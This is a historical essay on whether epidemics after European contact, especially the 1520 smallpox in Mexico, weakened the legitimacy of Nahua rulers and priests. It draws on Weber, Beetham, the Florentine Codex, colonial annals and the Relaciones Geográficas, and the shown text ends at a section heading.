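# Religious and political legitimacy crises caused by contact epidemics

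## What is a legitimacy crisis, and how could an epidemic cause one?

A contact epidemic occurs when outsiders bring a disease to a population that has never had it. After 1492, Europeans and Africans carried smallpox, measles, influenza and other infections to the Americas. *Virgin Soils Revisited* (Jones, 2003) puts the decline in the Indigenous population at as much as 95 percent within a century. Historians dispute the size of the decline and how much of it disease caused, since war, hunger and forced labour killed people at the same time.

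Some scholars argue that the epidemics also destroyed authority. Reff (1991), in *Disease, Depopulation, and Culture Change in Northwestern New Spain, 1518-1764*, studied a region of Mexico where Jesuit missionaries settled from 1591. As people died, harvest surpluses shrank, and the chiefs who had controlled them lost power. In Reff's account, native priests and shamans also lost influence because they could neither explain the suffering nor stop it. If this happened widely, colonisers met societies weaker than the number of survivors would suggest. Whether and how often it happened depends partly on what leaders' authority had been based on.

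### Two accounts of legitimacy

Legitimacy is the belief of the governed that an authority has the right to be obeyed. The definition goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), who observed in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that habit, affection and self-interest are too unreliable to sustain a system of rule, so all rulers also cultivate a belief in their right to rule. Weber distinguished legal authority, based on rules, from traditional authority, based on the sanctity of custom, and charismatic authority, based on a person's apparently superhuman gifts. Prophets, healers and war heroes have charismatic authority, and they must keep proving their gifts. Leaders who fail for long, especially if their followers don't benefit, will probably lose that authority. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who inherited the throne but had to do public penance after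 a defeat, drought or flood, and might even have to abdicate. A healer whose patients keep dying may lose authority in a similar way.

In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham called this account badly mistaken. He argued that power is legitimate because people can justify it in terms of their beliefs, rather than because they believe it is legitimate. It must meet three conditions: the holder gained and uses it according to established rules, rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify those rules, and the ruled express consent through a public act such as an oath or an acclamation.

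The Wendat, a confederacy in what is now Ontario whom the French called Huron, illustrate all three. *They Only Spoke in Sighs* (Labelle 2009) describes how they chose a civil headman. The senior woman of a clan nominated a man, usually from a hereditary line, and the existing headmen accepted or rejected him. The community expected him to be intelligent, diplomatic and brave. At the feast that followed, women had to join in the song for his dead predecessor, and if two of them did not, people foresaw disaster under the new headman.

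Beetham calls a breach of the rules illegitimacy, a gap between the rules and the beliefs behind them a legitimacy deficit, and the withdrawal of consent delegitimation. A deficit can open even when beliefs don't change, if circumstances make the old justification implausible. In an epidemic, for example, people may still believe that a priest ought to keep sickness away, and that belief puts a priest who cannot do so in trouble.

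A legitimacy crisis occurs when so many people stop believing in an authority's right to command that they stop obeying it or turn to a rival. Historians cannot ask Nahua farmers of 1521 what they thought of their rulers, so they have to look for the public signs that Beetham lists: how people came to office, what others expected of them, and who still swore loyalty or came when called. Weber cautioned that people also submit out of fear, self-interest or helplessness, so a town that surrendered to the Spaniards after an epidemic had not necessarily lost faith in its own lords.

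### The epidemics and their death tolls

In Europe smallpox circulated constantly, so most people caught it as children, and survivors were immune for life. In the Americas it infected Indigenous adults and children at the same time, while the Europeans among them mostly stayed well. This visible difference in death rates between two groups is called unequal mortality. Europe's pattern of childhood infection also helps to explain the timing of some outbreaks. In *European infectious disease and depopulation of the Wendat-Tionontate (Huron-Petun)*, Warrick traces the Wendat epidemics of 1634–40 to the large numbers of European children who arrived in the colonies in the 1630s.

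Death rates are hard to establish because no one had counted the population before the epidemic. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, reports estimates of Mexico's population in 1519 that range from 4.5 million to 30 million. A death rate of one quarter would mean about 1.1 million deaths at the low estimate and 7.5 million at the high one. The historian Francis Brooks had argued that the smallpox outbreak of 1520 was mild, like those in Europe. McCaa went back to the Spanish and Nahuatl texts and concluded that between one tenth and one half of the population died, perhaps near the midpoint of that range.

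The two later Mexican epidemics are known by the Nahuatl word for pestilence, cocoliztli. In *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002) estimate that the epidemic of 1545–48 killed 5 to 15 million people, though the upper figure is possible only if the high population estimates are right. They think the cause was a native virus that rodents carried and drought made worse. *The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA* describes another candidate, the bacterium *Salmonella enterica*, whose DNA Vågene and colleagues recovered from teeth in a cemetery linked to the same epidemic. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* (2021) still treats the pathogen as unknown. If the pathogen was native, neither outbreak was a contact epidemic in the strict sense, though both killed Indigenous people far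 more often than Europeans.

Further north the evidence is thinner. *New Hypothesis for Cause of Epidemic among Native Americans, New England, 1616–1619* (Marr and Cathey, 2010) reports mortality estimates from a third to 90 percent, none of them based on a reliable count of the dead or of the population. For the smallpox of 1633 and after, EBSCO's *Native American Smallpox Epidemics in the 17th Century* gives a death rate for the Mohawks, who lived west of New England. It also puts the population of the whole Iroquois confederacy at 160,000. That figure is hard to reconcile with Warrick's *A Population History of the Huron-Petun, A.D. 500-1650*, which says the archaeology of the Mohawks does not support such high numbers.

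The Wendat are better documented, through French eyewitness accounts and the remains of their villages. Community Stories' *Culmination of Iroquoian Wars* estimates that the Wendat and their Tionontaté neighbours numbered 23,000 in 1637 and 10,000 to 12,000 after the smallpox epidemic of 1639. The usual figure for the Cherokee comes from one man, the trader James Adair, whose 1775 book is excerpted in The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive.

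| Place and date | Probable disease | Share who died | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico, 1520 | Smallpox | One tenth to one half | McCaa | Fair for the order of magnitude |
| Central Mexico, 1545–48 | Cocoliztli, cause disputed | Up to 80 percent | Acuna-Soto and colleagues | Low; a high-end estimate |
| Central Mexico, 1576–78 | Cocoliztli, cause disputed | About half of those remaining | Acuna-Soto and colleagues | Low; a high-end estimate |
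| New England, 1616–19 | Unknown | One third to 90 percent | Marr and Cathey | Very low |
| New England and neighbours, from 1633 | Smallpox | Nearly 80 percent of Mohawks; no regional rate | EBSCO | Low |
| Wendat, 1634–40 | Several, ending with smallpox | Half to 60 percent | Labelle | Fair |
| Cherokee, 1738 | Smallpox | "Almost one half" | Adair, in The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive | Low; one witness |

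### Direct and indirect losses

Direct losses are the deaths and disabilities that a disease itself causes. Disability could matter as much as death in the short run. The conquistador Bernal Díaz recalled that the Spaniards entered Texcoco unopposed in January 1521 partly because many of its warriors were still too weak from smallpox to fight. Indirect losses are the further loss of strength when survivors cannot or will not act together. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

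Effective strength = survivors × share willing to resist × coordination

Coordination is a factor from 0 (everyone acts alone) to 1 (everyone acts as one body). An invented city has 10,000 fighters, of whom 90 percent are willing to resist, and a coordination of 0.8. Its effective strength is 7,200 (10,000 × 0.9 × 0.8). An epidemic then kills 3,000 of the fighters. If nothing else changes, strength falls to 5,040, a direct loss of 30 percent. If the epidemic also leaves only 60 percent of the survivors willing to fight and reduces coordination to 0.5, strength falls to 2,100, a total loss of 71 percent.

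No one has measured these factors for any sixteenth-century society, so the formula can help sort evidence but cannot produce an estimate. Its terms are also not independent, because a breakdown in cooperation can itself raise the death toll. When everybody fell ill at once in 1520, no one was left to bring water or make bread, and many people starved. McCaa cites an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99 in which 6 percent of the infected people who accepted nursing died, compared with 74 percent in a settlement that declined it. People chose whether to accept care, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

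Indirect losses also need not involve legitimacy. An army whose captains have died fights badly even if its soldiers still revere them. Showing that an epidemic caused a legitimacy crisis therefore requires evidence of what the survivors thought and whom they obeyed, not just evidence that they fought badly.

### Four channels from epidemic to lost authority

An epidemic can cause a legitimacy crisis most directly by killing rulers. Each Nahua city-state, or altepetl, had its own ruler, the tlatoani. In Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, a new tlatoani customarily proved himself by raiding subject towns soon after taking power. Cuitlahuac died of smallpox there in 1520 after eighty days in office, and his young successor Cuauhtemoc had no chance to make such a campaign before the Spaniards returned. If several heirs die together, or elders die before passing on the customs, a successor may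 also fail Beetham's test of the rules.

Rites may also fail during an epidemic, which exposes ritual specialists, the priests, shamans and healers whose standing rests on dealing with unseen powers, to the test that Weber described. Adair wrote that Cherokee healers broke their medicine pots and threw away their sacred objects after their treatments failed in 1738. Unequal mortality could make such a failure more damaging, because newcomers who died at lower rates seemed to be protected by their god. The historian William McNeill built a well-known argument on this contrast.

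Leaders who lose credibility in an epidemic are most vulnerable when a rival authority offers protection. Reff found that people in northwestern Mexico valued baptism and other rites that might keep disease away more than the crops and tools the Jesuits brought. Baptism did not prevent disease, but in Reff's view the missionaries took on a role that native priests and chiefs no longer filled.

The remaining channel is what survivors expect of each other. Someone may still think the ruler rightful but stay at home, because resistance is pointless if nobody else turns out. Such expectations can change quickly. Beetham's example is Eastern Europe in 1989, where communist governments fell within months once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would no longer defend them. Those governments had lost their legitimacy long before, and only the threat of force had kept people obedient.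 After an epidemic, by contrast, people could still believe in their ruler's legitimacy but no longer have confidence in their neighbours. That alone would not be a legitimacy crisis, although it might look like one from outside.

An epidemic does not always cause a legitimacy crisis in these ways, because survivors can blame the newcomers instead. At a Wendat council in January 1637, the headman Taretande accused the Jesuits of causing the sickness by sorcery, and several other headmen wanted to expel them. Both reactions can occur in the same society. NCpedia reports that the epidemic of 1738–39 almost destroyed the perceived power of Cherokee medicine men and deepened distrust of the English.

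### Who wrote the sources, and why

Conquerors wrote the first accounts, usually to ask for something. Hernán Cortés, who had invaded Mexico against orders, needed the emperor's pardon and hoped for rewards. McCaa counts about half a page on smallpox in some 250 pages of Cortés's letters. In that passage, from May 1522, Cortés says that many chiefs had died and that their people wanted him to appoint the successors. The deaths are probably real, but the claim about what the people wanted was very convenient for him. In the early 1540s, Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, claiming compensation for his service, wrote that more than a quarter of the people had died and that God had miraculously removed these enemies from the Spaniards' path.

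Missionaries, by contrast, had reason to say that God had punished idolatry and opened the way to baptism, because that story gave meaning to their work and suited the superiors who read their reports. The Franciscan friar Toribio de Motolinía, who reached Mexico in 1524, compared the country's sufferings to the ten plagues of Egypt. His *Memoriales* then listed the differences and blamed most of the Mexican plagues on human cruelty. The *Historia*, an abridgement made in Spain, cut that passage and added a phrase about God punishing the land. It also changed the death toll from "half" the people in some provinces to "more than half" in most. Many modern readers have known only the abridgement, with its harsher doctrine and higher death toll.

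Native annalists recorded the main events of each year, often the deaths and accessions of rulers. The annals of Tecamachalco, in a copy from the 1590s, list smallpox as the event of 1520 and never mention the conquest. These writers worked under Spanish rule, after Christian authorities had destroyed many older records, and noble families had an interest in how the annals presented their line. Nahua elders who had lived through the war supplied the conquest narrative in the Florentine Codex, an encyclopaedia of Nahua life compiled by the Franciscan Bernardino de Sahagún.

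English colonists wanted land, and Jones quotes John Smith's remark that God had provided the country for the English by "destroying the natives by the plague". Adair's more peculiar bias came from his belief that Native Americans descended from the ancient Jews. He read Cherokee medicine as a relic of Jewish practice and Cherokee healers as schemers guilty of "priest-craft". Kracht (2015), reviewing Paul Kelton's *Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs*, notes that later writers took Adair's single episode to represent Indigenous medicine everywhere. Kelton complains more broadly, in University of Kansas' *Book details misconceptions about smallpox's role in Native depopulation* (2015), that popular histories of conquest by germs rest on such anecdotes.

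Such witnesses are most believable when they report something that hurts their own cause, because they have no reason to invent it. The Jesuit Jérôme Lalemant, for example, conceded that deaths had been most numerous in the places where the missionaries were most welcome and had baptised the most people.

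## Did Indigenous accounts present the epidemics as divine judgment?

The fullest Indigenous account of the 1520 smallpox epidemic mentions neither gods nor sin. This is surprising, because Nahua priests had an old and elaborate prayer for times when a god sent sickness in anger. In popular histories of the conquest, however, smallpox persuades the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan and its twin city Tlatelolco, that their gods have condemned or abandoned them. Such a belief could have weakened the authority of rulers and priests faster than the deaths alone.

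### Smallpox in the Florentine Codex

The account is in the Florentine Codex, whose Book 12 covers the war with the Spaniards. Sahagún and his Nahua assistants wrote the text in Nahuatl, alongside a freer Spanish version. McCaa quotes Sahagún's explanation that he first wrote down the elders' narrative in Nahuatl, around 1555. Sahagún later found their version so hostile to the Spaniards that he wrote his own history to balance it. He therefore probably did not dictate their story, but elders speaking to a friar in a conquered city still had reason to be careful about what they said of their old religion.

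The historian James Lockhart translated both columns of the smallpox chapter in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 29*. The elders described pustules covering people's faces, heads and chests. The sick lay in their houses unable to turn over, and cried out whenever they moved. Many starved because nobody was left to look after them. People whose pustules were far apart suffered less and seldom died, but many survivors had scarred faces and some went blind. After sixty days, or three months of the Nahua calendar, the disease moved on towards Chalco, south-east of the city. It had greatly weakened the Mexica warriors by the time the Spaniards came back.

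The elders therefore did connect the epidemic with the defeat, but in military terms. Sahagún could easily have added a moral in the Spanish column, but he did not. The column repeats the symptoms, the hunger and the sixty days, then moves directly to the Spanish advance.

They also placed the outbreak "before the Spaniards appeared to us". McCaa takes this to mean before the Spaniards appeared again, since Cortés had already spent months in Tenochtitlan and been driven out. During the outbreak the Spaniards were in Tlaxcala, some way to the east. People in Tenochtitlan could not see healthy Spaniards among the dying, so it was much harder to notice there than in a mission village that the two groups died at different rates.

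The elders may still have had an opinion about the cause that they kept to themselves. Wieser (2023), in *The Ten Plagues of the New World*, quotes the anthropologist Barry Isaac's suggestion that many Indigenous witnesses of about 1580 avoided the question because they did not dare to say their old gods sent sickness and were not yet ready to say that the Christian God did. The elders of 1555 may have been equally cautious, or they may not have known what to think. Nobles from Tlatelolco told Sahagún, for another part of the codex, that nobody had seen or suffered such a disease in Mexico before.

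### Sickness as the anger of Tezcatlipoca

Nahuas thought of disease as a punishment independently of Christianity. Book 6 of the codex contains formal speeches and prayers that Sahagún gathered in 1547. It opens with a prayer in which priests asked Tezcatlipoca, one of the most powerful Nahua gods, to end a pestilence. León-Portilla's *Paleografía y traducción del náhuatl al español del capítulo 1* (2019) translates the prayer into Spanish. The priests used several of the god's names, including Titlacahuan, "he whose slaves we are", and Moyocoyatzin, "he who does as he pleases".

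The priest begins by humbling himself and hoping not to anger Tezcatlipoca further. He acknowledges that the sickness was decided in the heavens and in the land of the dead. He says the god's anger has come down, and with it "the stick and the stone", a Nahuatl expression for punishment. Commoners, warriors and old people are dying, and so are babies who have barely learned to play with bits of broken pottery. Nobody looks after anyone else, and children starve because their mothers and fathers have left them. The priest asks whether Tezcatlipoca has abandoned his people for good. He also hints that the god would lose something too, since weeds and stones would fill the empty city and his temple mounds would fall apart.

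The priest's plea for mercy compares the city to a small child. Tezcatlipoca has punished it as a parent might, by pulling its ear and using icy water and nettles. Perhaps the child has now listened and scolded itself, in which case the punishment has achieved its purpose and can stop. The priest adds that everyone owes death as a tribute anyway, and that the lord of the dead is always thirsty for people. He asks the god to pity infants who know nothing and the poor who have never known comfort. If Tezcatlipoca needs warriors, they could die in battle and go to the house of the sun.

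This is a form of divine judgment, but it differs from the one missionaries preached. The priest never says what the city did wrong. The punishment is meant to correct, but it also falls on babies who cannot have deserved it, and the god who sends it does as he pleases. A friar who blamed an epidemic on idolatry or human sacrifice named a specific offence and a remedy, which was to give up the old religion.

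Much of the prayer appears to be older than the conquest. León-Portilla, in *Oraciones a Tezcatlipoca en las pestilencias, hambrunas y guerras*, finds no trace of Christian additions in it or in the two prayers that follow. The content supports him, since a friar would hardly have invented a thirsty lord of the dead or a heaven for warriors. Sahagún or his assistants must have written the heading, however, because it refers to Tezcatlipoca as the god people used to have and includes the Spanish words for rhetoric and moral philosophy. The speakers' memories may also have shaped the prayer, which they gave to Sahagún during the great epidemic of 1545–48, in which he claimed to have buried 10,000 people in Tlatelolco. The starving children with nobody to feed them could be a traditional image or something the speakers had just seen.

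Nahuas could also explain disease without an angry god. Wieser describes tlazolli, a word for both physical filth and moral failing. A person who accumulated tlazolli could attract harmful influences, including sickness, and pass them on to others. In 1585 the Indigenous town council of Tlaxcala worried that the stench of sweating textile workers was helping disease spread. European medicine also held that foul air caused epidemics and that immoral people could give it off.

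### Omens and the death of the gods

The supernatural warnings in Book 12 concern the conquest rather than the smallpox. The book opens with eight omens that supposedly appeared before the Spaniards arrived. They include a temple that burst into flames, a woman who wept in the night and a bird with a mirror on its head, but no disease. *Omens Predicting Catastrophe* (Fitch 2004) reproduces the description of a huge blaze that lit the eastern sky every night for a year. According to the text, this happened ten years before the Spaniards came and began in the year 12-House. Those dates conflict, because the Nahuas counted 1520 as 2-Flint, which makes 12-House 1517, only two years before Cortés landed.

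In a 1992 article, the historian Felipe Fernández-Armesto argued that the omens were composed later and based partly on European books. Ancient writers such as Plutarch and Josephus described similar signs before the fall of great men and cities, and Sahagún's assistants had studied Latin at the Franciscan college in Tlatelolco. Other evidence suggests that at least some of the omens are late. Ancient Pages' *Did The 8 Omens Of The Aztecs Foretell The End* notes that no historical record exists of the flood in one of them, and quotes a study suggesting that a native historian of the colonial period composed or embellished the episode.

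The same study notes that people living beside the lake were familiar with real floods and sometimes took them as signs of disaster. Nahua histories also placed omens before the fall of Tollan, a famous older city, and before the deaths of rulers. The assistants could therefore have followed a Nahua convention, a European model or both. In either case, the omens are poor evidence of what people believed in 1519 or 1520. They are better evidence that, a generation later, educated Nahuas wanted the conquest to have been foretold, as they believed earlier disasters had been.

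The most famous statement that the old gods had failed comes from Sahagún's *Colloquies*, a dialogue between the first twelve Franciscans in Mexico and a group of Nahua lords and priests. In the Nahuatl text (Mexican edition, 1986), the priests ask the friars to let them die, since their gods have already died. Sahagún set the dialogue in 1524 but wrote it in 1564, with the help of Nahua scholars and elders. He reached Mexico only in 1529, so he cannot have heard the conversation himself.

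The priests spend the rest of the speech defending their faith, although those words alone sound like the despair of men who have lost it. They say that their gods gave their ancestors life and food, and that they cannot simply abandon such old customs. They warn that the common people might rise up if anyone told them to stop worshipping, and add that losing the power to govern is already enough. Their argument is about defeat in war, not sickness. The speech may preserve some of what Nahua priests said to the friars in the 1520s, but it is a literary reconstruction from forty years later and cannot show that smallpox had convinced them that their gods were dead.

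### Annals from Mexico, Guatemala and Yucatán

Nahua annalists usually gave the smallpox of 1520 a line or two, often to record which lords had died of it. The *Annals of Tlatelolco*, whose older copy probably dates from the 1540s, devote about 4,000 words to the conquest and two lines to the epidemic. The writer reports, without mentioning any god, that people had coughs, fever and pox, and that the Spaniards came back when the sickness eased.

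Brevity was normal in these works. Many began as painted histories, in which a wrapped corpse stood for a death, and such pictures could record an event much more easily than explain it. The painters still marked epidemics as unusual. Wieser describes a page in the *Codex Telleriano-Remensis* that shows the epidemic of 1545 as a heap of corpses, beside a single wrapped body for an ordinary death. In the *Codex Aubin*, a history of Tenochtitlan, red spots cover the bodies of rulers who died of epidemic disease. The pictures convey horror at this way of dying but do not indicate who sent the disease.

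Wieser sees a hint of divine causation in the annals of Tecamachalco, whose writers called smallpox teozahuatl, or "divine rash". The hint is slight, because Nahuatl speakers also used the prefix teo- for things that were merely extraordinary. Moreover, McCaa quotes the 1520 entry with the more ordinary name huey zahuatl, "great rash".

The annals of the Kaqchikel, a Maya people of highland Guatemala, are much more emotional. Members of a noble family wrote them in the later sixteenth century. Smallpox reached the Kaqchikel several years before the first Spanish army, so they had no healthy Spaniards to compare themselves with. The writer remembers the terrible number of dead and the "heavy shadows and black night" that closed around his fathers and grandfathers, and ends, "We were born to die!" The passages that Wieser quotes about this epidemic name no divine cause. However, the same annals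 attribute the deaths in the epidemic of 1560 to "the will of our powerful God".

Chimalpahin, a Nahua historian from Chalco who wrote in the early seventeenth century, made a similar distinction. For 1520 he listed the nobles who had died of the disease and gave no reason. For 1576 he wrote that it was the will of God that people should suffer. The brevity of the genre cannot fully explain why he and the Kaqchikel writers left God out of their entries for 1520, since both mentioned him when describing a later epidemic. By then they and their communities were Christian, and the Christian God was the natural explanation for a disaster.

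Wieser finds that most of the Indigenous writers who mentioned God's will or anger did not say what had provoked it. One exception is Diego Muñoz Camargo, a historian of Tlaxcala with a Spanish father and a Nahua mother, who referred vaguely to "our sins" in the 1580s. Accepting an epidemic as God's will was politically useful. Spanish settlers justified taking Indigenous land and labour by arguing that the natives were sinful pagans, and Indigenous nobles who wrote as pious Christians weakened that argument.

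The *Chilam Balam of Chumayel*, a Maya book from Yucatán, blames outsiders instead. It survives in a copy from 1782, though parts of it are much older. The writer recalls a time before foreigners arrived, when people had no smallpox, fever or aching bones. According to the writer, the foreigners brought shameful things and their sexual sins caused the people's sickness. Afterwards, the writer adds, the Maya had no more lucky days and no great priest.

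The healthy past is idealized, since people in the Americas already suffered from tuberculosis and other infections. It is also unclear which foreigners the writer meant. He counted three arrivals and connected the sin with Nacxit Xuchit, a figure from legends about earlier invaders from central Mexico, so he may have merged the Spaniards with conquerors who had come centuries before. The passage attributes sickness to the newcomers' wrongdoing, and no god in it judges the Maya or their priests.

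### Spanish writers and the Christian God

The claim that a god used smallpox to decide the war comes from Spaniards. Several conquerors made it, including Vázquez de Tapia, who thanked God for removing the enemy. Francisco de Aguilar, a soldier who later became a Dominican friar, wrote that God had sent the disease when fighting had exhausted the Christians. Cortés's biographer, Francisco López de Gómara, claimed that the natives got smallpox in return for the syphilis they had given the Spaniards.

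Cortés did not describe the epidemic as divine judgment, although he often called the natives sinful. Wieser suspects this was because Cortés's allies caught the disease before his enemies did. The only leader he named as a smallpox victim was Maxixcatzin of Tlaxcala, one of his most valuable supporters. An epidemic that killed both allies and enemies was hard to present as evidence of God's favour, and writers who treated it as a miracle had to omit the allies' deaths.

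Motolinía, writing around 1542, gave the religious interpretation its most influential form. He called smallpox the first of ten plagues with which God had struck the country, and Wieser notes that he connected them with the human sacrifices of the past. In his *Memoriales*, however, he described large differences between these plagues and those of Egypt. He wrote that all ten had killed people in Mexico, whereas only the last had done so in Egypt. Whole Mexican households died and left their homes empty, while every Egyptian house had someone left to mourn the dead. Some of the Mexican plagues lasted a very long time, but the Egyptian ones were over in days. God had ordered the plagues of Egypt but merely permitted the human cruelty behind most of the Mexican ones.

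McCaa concludes from this list that Motolinía was arguing against the popular view of the conquest as the fulfilment of a biblical prophecy. Wieser finds him more ambiguous, because he spoke of God's anger at "our sins", which included those of Spaniards. On either reading, Motolinía accused Spaniards as well as Indigenous people. The abridged *Historia* omitted the list, which made it much easier to use against Indigenous people. The Mexican historian Edmundo O'Gorman argued that the *Historia* was meant to support the repeal of the New Laws, the 1542 code that limited colonists' control of Indigenous labour.

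Sahagún's own history of the conquest, finished in 1585, shows how much the meaning of the epidemic depended on who told the story. The elders of Book 12 had described pustules and hunger. Sahagún wrote that many lords and veteran soldiers had died. He also described the Spaniards recovering in Tlaxcala, encouraged by reinforcements and by the deaths in the enemy city, and "firmly believing that God was on their side". In the passages McCaa quotes, he attributes this belief to the Spanish soldiers, not to the Mexica.

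Later friars disagreed about whose sins were to blame, and after the epidemic of 1576 some argued that God was punishing the Spaniards by taking away their workers. Varella's *A peste (da servidão) no índio fraco* (2022) examines the Franciscan Gerónimo de Mendieta, who reported in the 1590s that Indigenous people, guided by confession, accepted sickness as God's punishment for their sins. If he was right, the friars had taught them this interpretation. Mendieta himself blamed all the pestilences on the repartimiento, the system under which colonial officials forced Indigenous men to work for Spaniards.

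### What towns told the king

In 1577 Philip II of Spain sent his officials in the Americas a questionnaire of fifty questions. Question 5 asked whether each district had once had more people, and why the number had changed. Question 15 asked in part whether people had been healthier in the past, and why. Officials compiled the replies, known as the Relaciones Geográficas, until about 1585. They come closer than any other source to a survey of what Indigenous communities thought about their decline.

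Nuttall, in *The Causes of the Physical Degeneracy of Mexican Indians*, translated extracts from the replies of nine towns in central Mexico and Oaxaca. Seven of the extracts contain a clear explanation for the decline in health, and some contain several:

| Explanation | Number of towns | Towns |
|---|---|---|
| Richer food or a more comfortable life | 6 | Acolman, Tequizistlan, Tepechpan, Teotihuacan, Chichicapa, Ocelotepec |
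| Less work | 5 | Acolman, Tepechpan, Teotihuacan, Miahuatlan, Ocelotepec |
| Drinking pulque, an alcoholic drink made from agave | 3 | Tequizistlan, Tepechpan, Teotihuacan |
| Marrying too young | 3 | Miahuatlan, Chichicapa, Ocelotepec |
| A god's anger or punishment | 0 | None |

Informants in Teotihuacan said that most people had once lived on cactus leaves, roots, mice and snakes and had been healthier for it. Those in Ocelotepec recalled that children used to start work at six or seven and that men married at forty, and claimed that people had lived to a hundred or more. In Tepechpan, people remembered a disease like smallpox that killed a great many about a year before Cortés arrived, which puts the epidemic too early. They said they had never been free of illness since and did not know why.

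It seems odd that survivors of such epidemics complained about too much comfort, but this is probably partly because officials mostly questioned native lords. Varella notes that these men were exempt from the labour draft and resented the loss of their old privileges. In Tepeucila, for example, only lords had once been allowed to eat turkey and deer, and now everyone ate deer. A lord who said that commoners were dying of luxury was also complaining that they no longer behaved as commoners should. Nuttall thought the answers cast doubt on the usual view that Spanish cruelty had caused the high death rate, but they are weak evidence against it because Spanish officials wrote them down for a Spanish king.

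Other towns gave a wider range of answers. At Tepoztlán, the informants said that their ancestors had gone naked, slept on the ground, bathed twice a day and stayed healthy. They said that people now wore shirts and slept in beds, and fell ill and died as soon as the air touched them. They added that in the old days people had burned their dead instead of burying them. Juan Bautista Pomar, a noble of mixed descent who compiled the report for Texcoco, blamed hunger, exhaustion and the misery of forced labour. Several reports, including those from Totolapan and Tenamaxtlan, record that people did not know the cause.

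A few reports do mention gods. According to Wieser, informants in Tuxcacuesco, in western Mexico, and in Huatulco, on the Pacific coast, connected disease with the end of the old worship. The people of Huatulco reportedly said that their gods used to tell them how to cure the sick. They were blaming conversion, but more for the loss of this advice than for making the gods angry. In Tiripetío, in Michoacán, people attributed a kind motive to the Christian God. They believed he had let their ancestors live long to give them time to reject the devil, and that he was taking people to heaven sooner now that they were good Christians.

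These examples do not show how common each view was. Pardo-Tomás (2014), in *«Antiguamente vivían más sanos que ahora»*, stresses that the reports are uneven. Some officials skipped the question or wrote "not known", others repeated the conquerors' clichés, and only some passed on what Indigenous representatives had told them. Nuttall's nine towns also come from a single set of reports. The answers do show that, sixty years after the conquest, native leaders who were asked directly why so many people had died could answer at length without mentioning a god.

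### The dates of the accounts

No surviving Indigenous account dates from the 1520 epidemic. Arranging the main texts by date shows who used the idea of divine judgment and when.

| Text | When written | Epidemic | Cause or meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vázquez de Tapia's claim for compensation | Early 1540s, about 20 years later | 1520 | The Christian God killed Spain's enemies |
| Motolinía's *Memoriales* | About 1542, some 20 years later | 1520 and after | God's punishment, with most of the suffering due to human cruelty |
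| *Annals of Tlatelolco* | Probably 1540s, 20 years or more later | 1520 | None |
| Florentine Codex, Book 6, chapter 1 | 1547 | Any pestilence | The anger of Tezcatlipoca |
| Florentine Codex, Book 12, chapter 29 | About 1555, 35 years later | 1520 | None |
| Kaqchikel annals | Later sixteenth century | 1520 and 1560 | None for 1520; the will of God for 1560 |
| Relaciones Geográficas | 1577–85, about 60 years later | All since the conquest | Way of life, overwork or unknown; occasionally the old gods or the Christian God |
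| Sahagún's history of the conquest | 1585, 65 years later | 1520 | The Spaniards believed that God was with them |
| Chimalpahin | Early seventeenth century | 1520 and 1576 | None for 1520; the will of God for 1576 |
| *Chilam Balam of Chumayel* | Copy of 1782 | Unclear | The sins of foreigners |

Within about twenty years, Spaniards were calling the smallpox of 1520 an act of the Christian God. The Indigenous annalists began to mention God's will when they described epidemics that struck after their conversion. The Mexica of 1520 therefore probably did not see the disease as his judgment on them, since most of them knew almost nothing about him.

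The people of Tenochtitlan may well have seen the epidemic as the work of Tezcatlipoca. Their priests had a prayer to him for epidemics, and very likely used it or something like it that autumn. But people who believe their own god is angry have no obvious reason to desert his priests, who know how to plead with him. The prayer even allowed for failure, because Tezcatlipoca did as he pleased and might already have decided that the city's people should die.

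## What happened to political authority when rulers died of disease?

Within a few months in 1520, smallpox killed the ruler of Tenochtitlan and the lords of several other towns, including some who had sided with the Spaniards. Their people had to find successors during a war. Cortés claimed that some of them asked him to choose. If they did, an invader was deciding who could rightfully rule. How much they gave up by asking depends on what had made a ruler rightful.

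### How a man became tlatoani

In Tenochtitlan, leading nobles chose each tlatoani from the close male relatives of earlier rulers, so a brother or nephew could succeed as well as a son. Cuitlahuac was Moctezuma's brother. Cuauhtemoc, who followed him, was a nephew or other close relative who had married one of Moctezuma's daughters. The chosen man received a turquoise diadem and other regalia in a series of rites before his customary first campaign.

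Priests prayed to Tezcatlipoca both when a ruler took office and when one died. León-Portilla (2013) translates the two prayers from Book 6 of the Florentine Codex into Spanish in *Paleografía y traducción del náhuatl al español del Códice florentino*. The letter n stands where the priest would say the ruler's name, so the same texts could be used for any ruler.

In the prayer for a new ruler, office is a heavy load that earlier rulers have put down and the new man must pick up. Office, which the Nahuas called "the mat and the seat", belongs to Tezcatlipoca, who lends it for a short time. The priests are unsure that he has chosen well. The man may steal, pick quarrels or lose his position by sleeping too much. The god may change his mind within five or ten days, since he amuses himself at people's expense. He will throw a bad ruler on the dungheap and give him blindness, paralysis and rags.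 The priests ask the god to guide the new ruler, keep him from arrogance and send him to war, and to take him to the house of the sun if he dies there.

Smallpox blinded and disabled people, so a Nahua who knew this prayer could have taken a ruler's illness as a sign that the god had dismissed him. There is no evidence that anyone thought this about Cuitlahuac. The annals of Tenochtitlan, which McCaa quotes, count him as the city's tenth ruler and treat him no differently from the others.

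In the prayer on a ruler's death, the priest describes what a city lost when it had no ruler. He says the dead man has gone to a house without windows and joined the rulers before him, whom he names. He calls the city an orphan whose torch has gone out. He asks who will calm people when they fight, appoint the other authorities, sound the drum that calls men to war, and gather the warriors. He worries that the city may break apart, and begs Tezcatlipoca to name a successor soon.

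The Nahuas had a procedure to follow when a ruler died, and the death did not discredit the office. But until someone filled the office, nobody could properly call up an army or settle a quarrel between nobles, so repeated deaths would make coordination harder.

### The deaths of 1520

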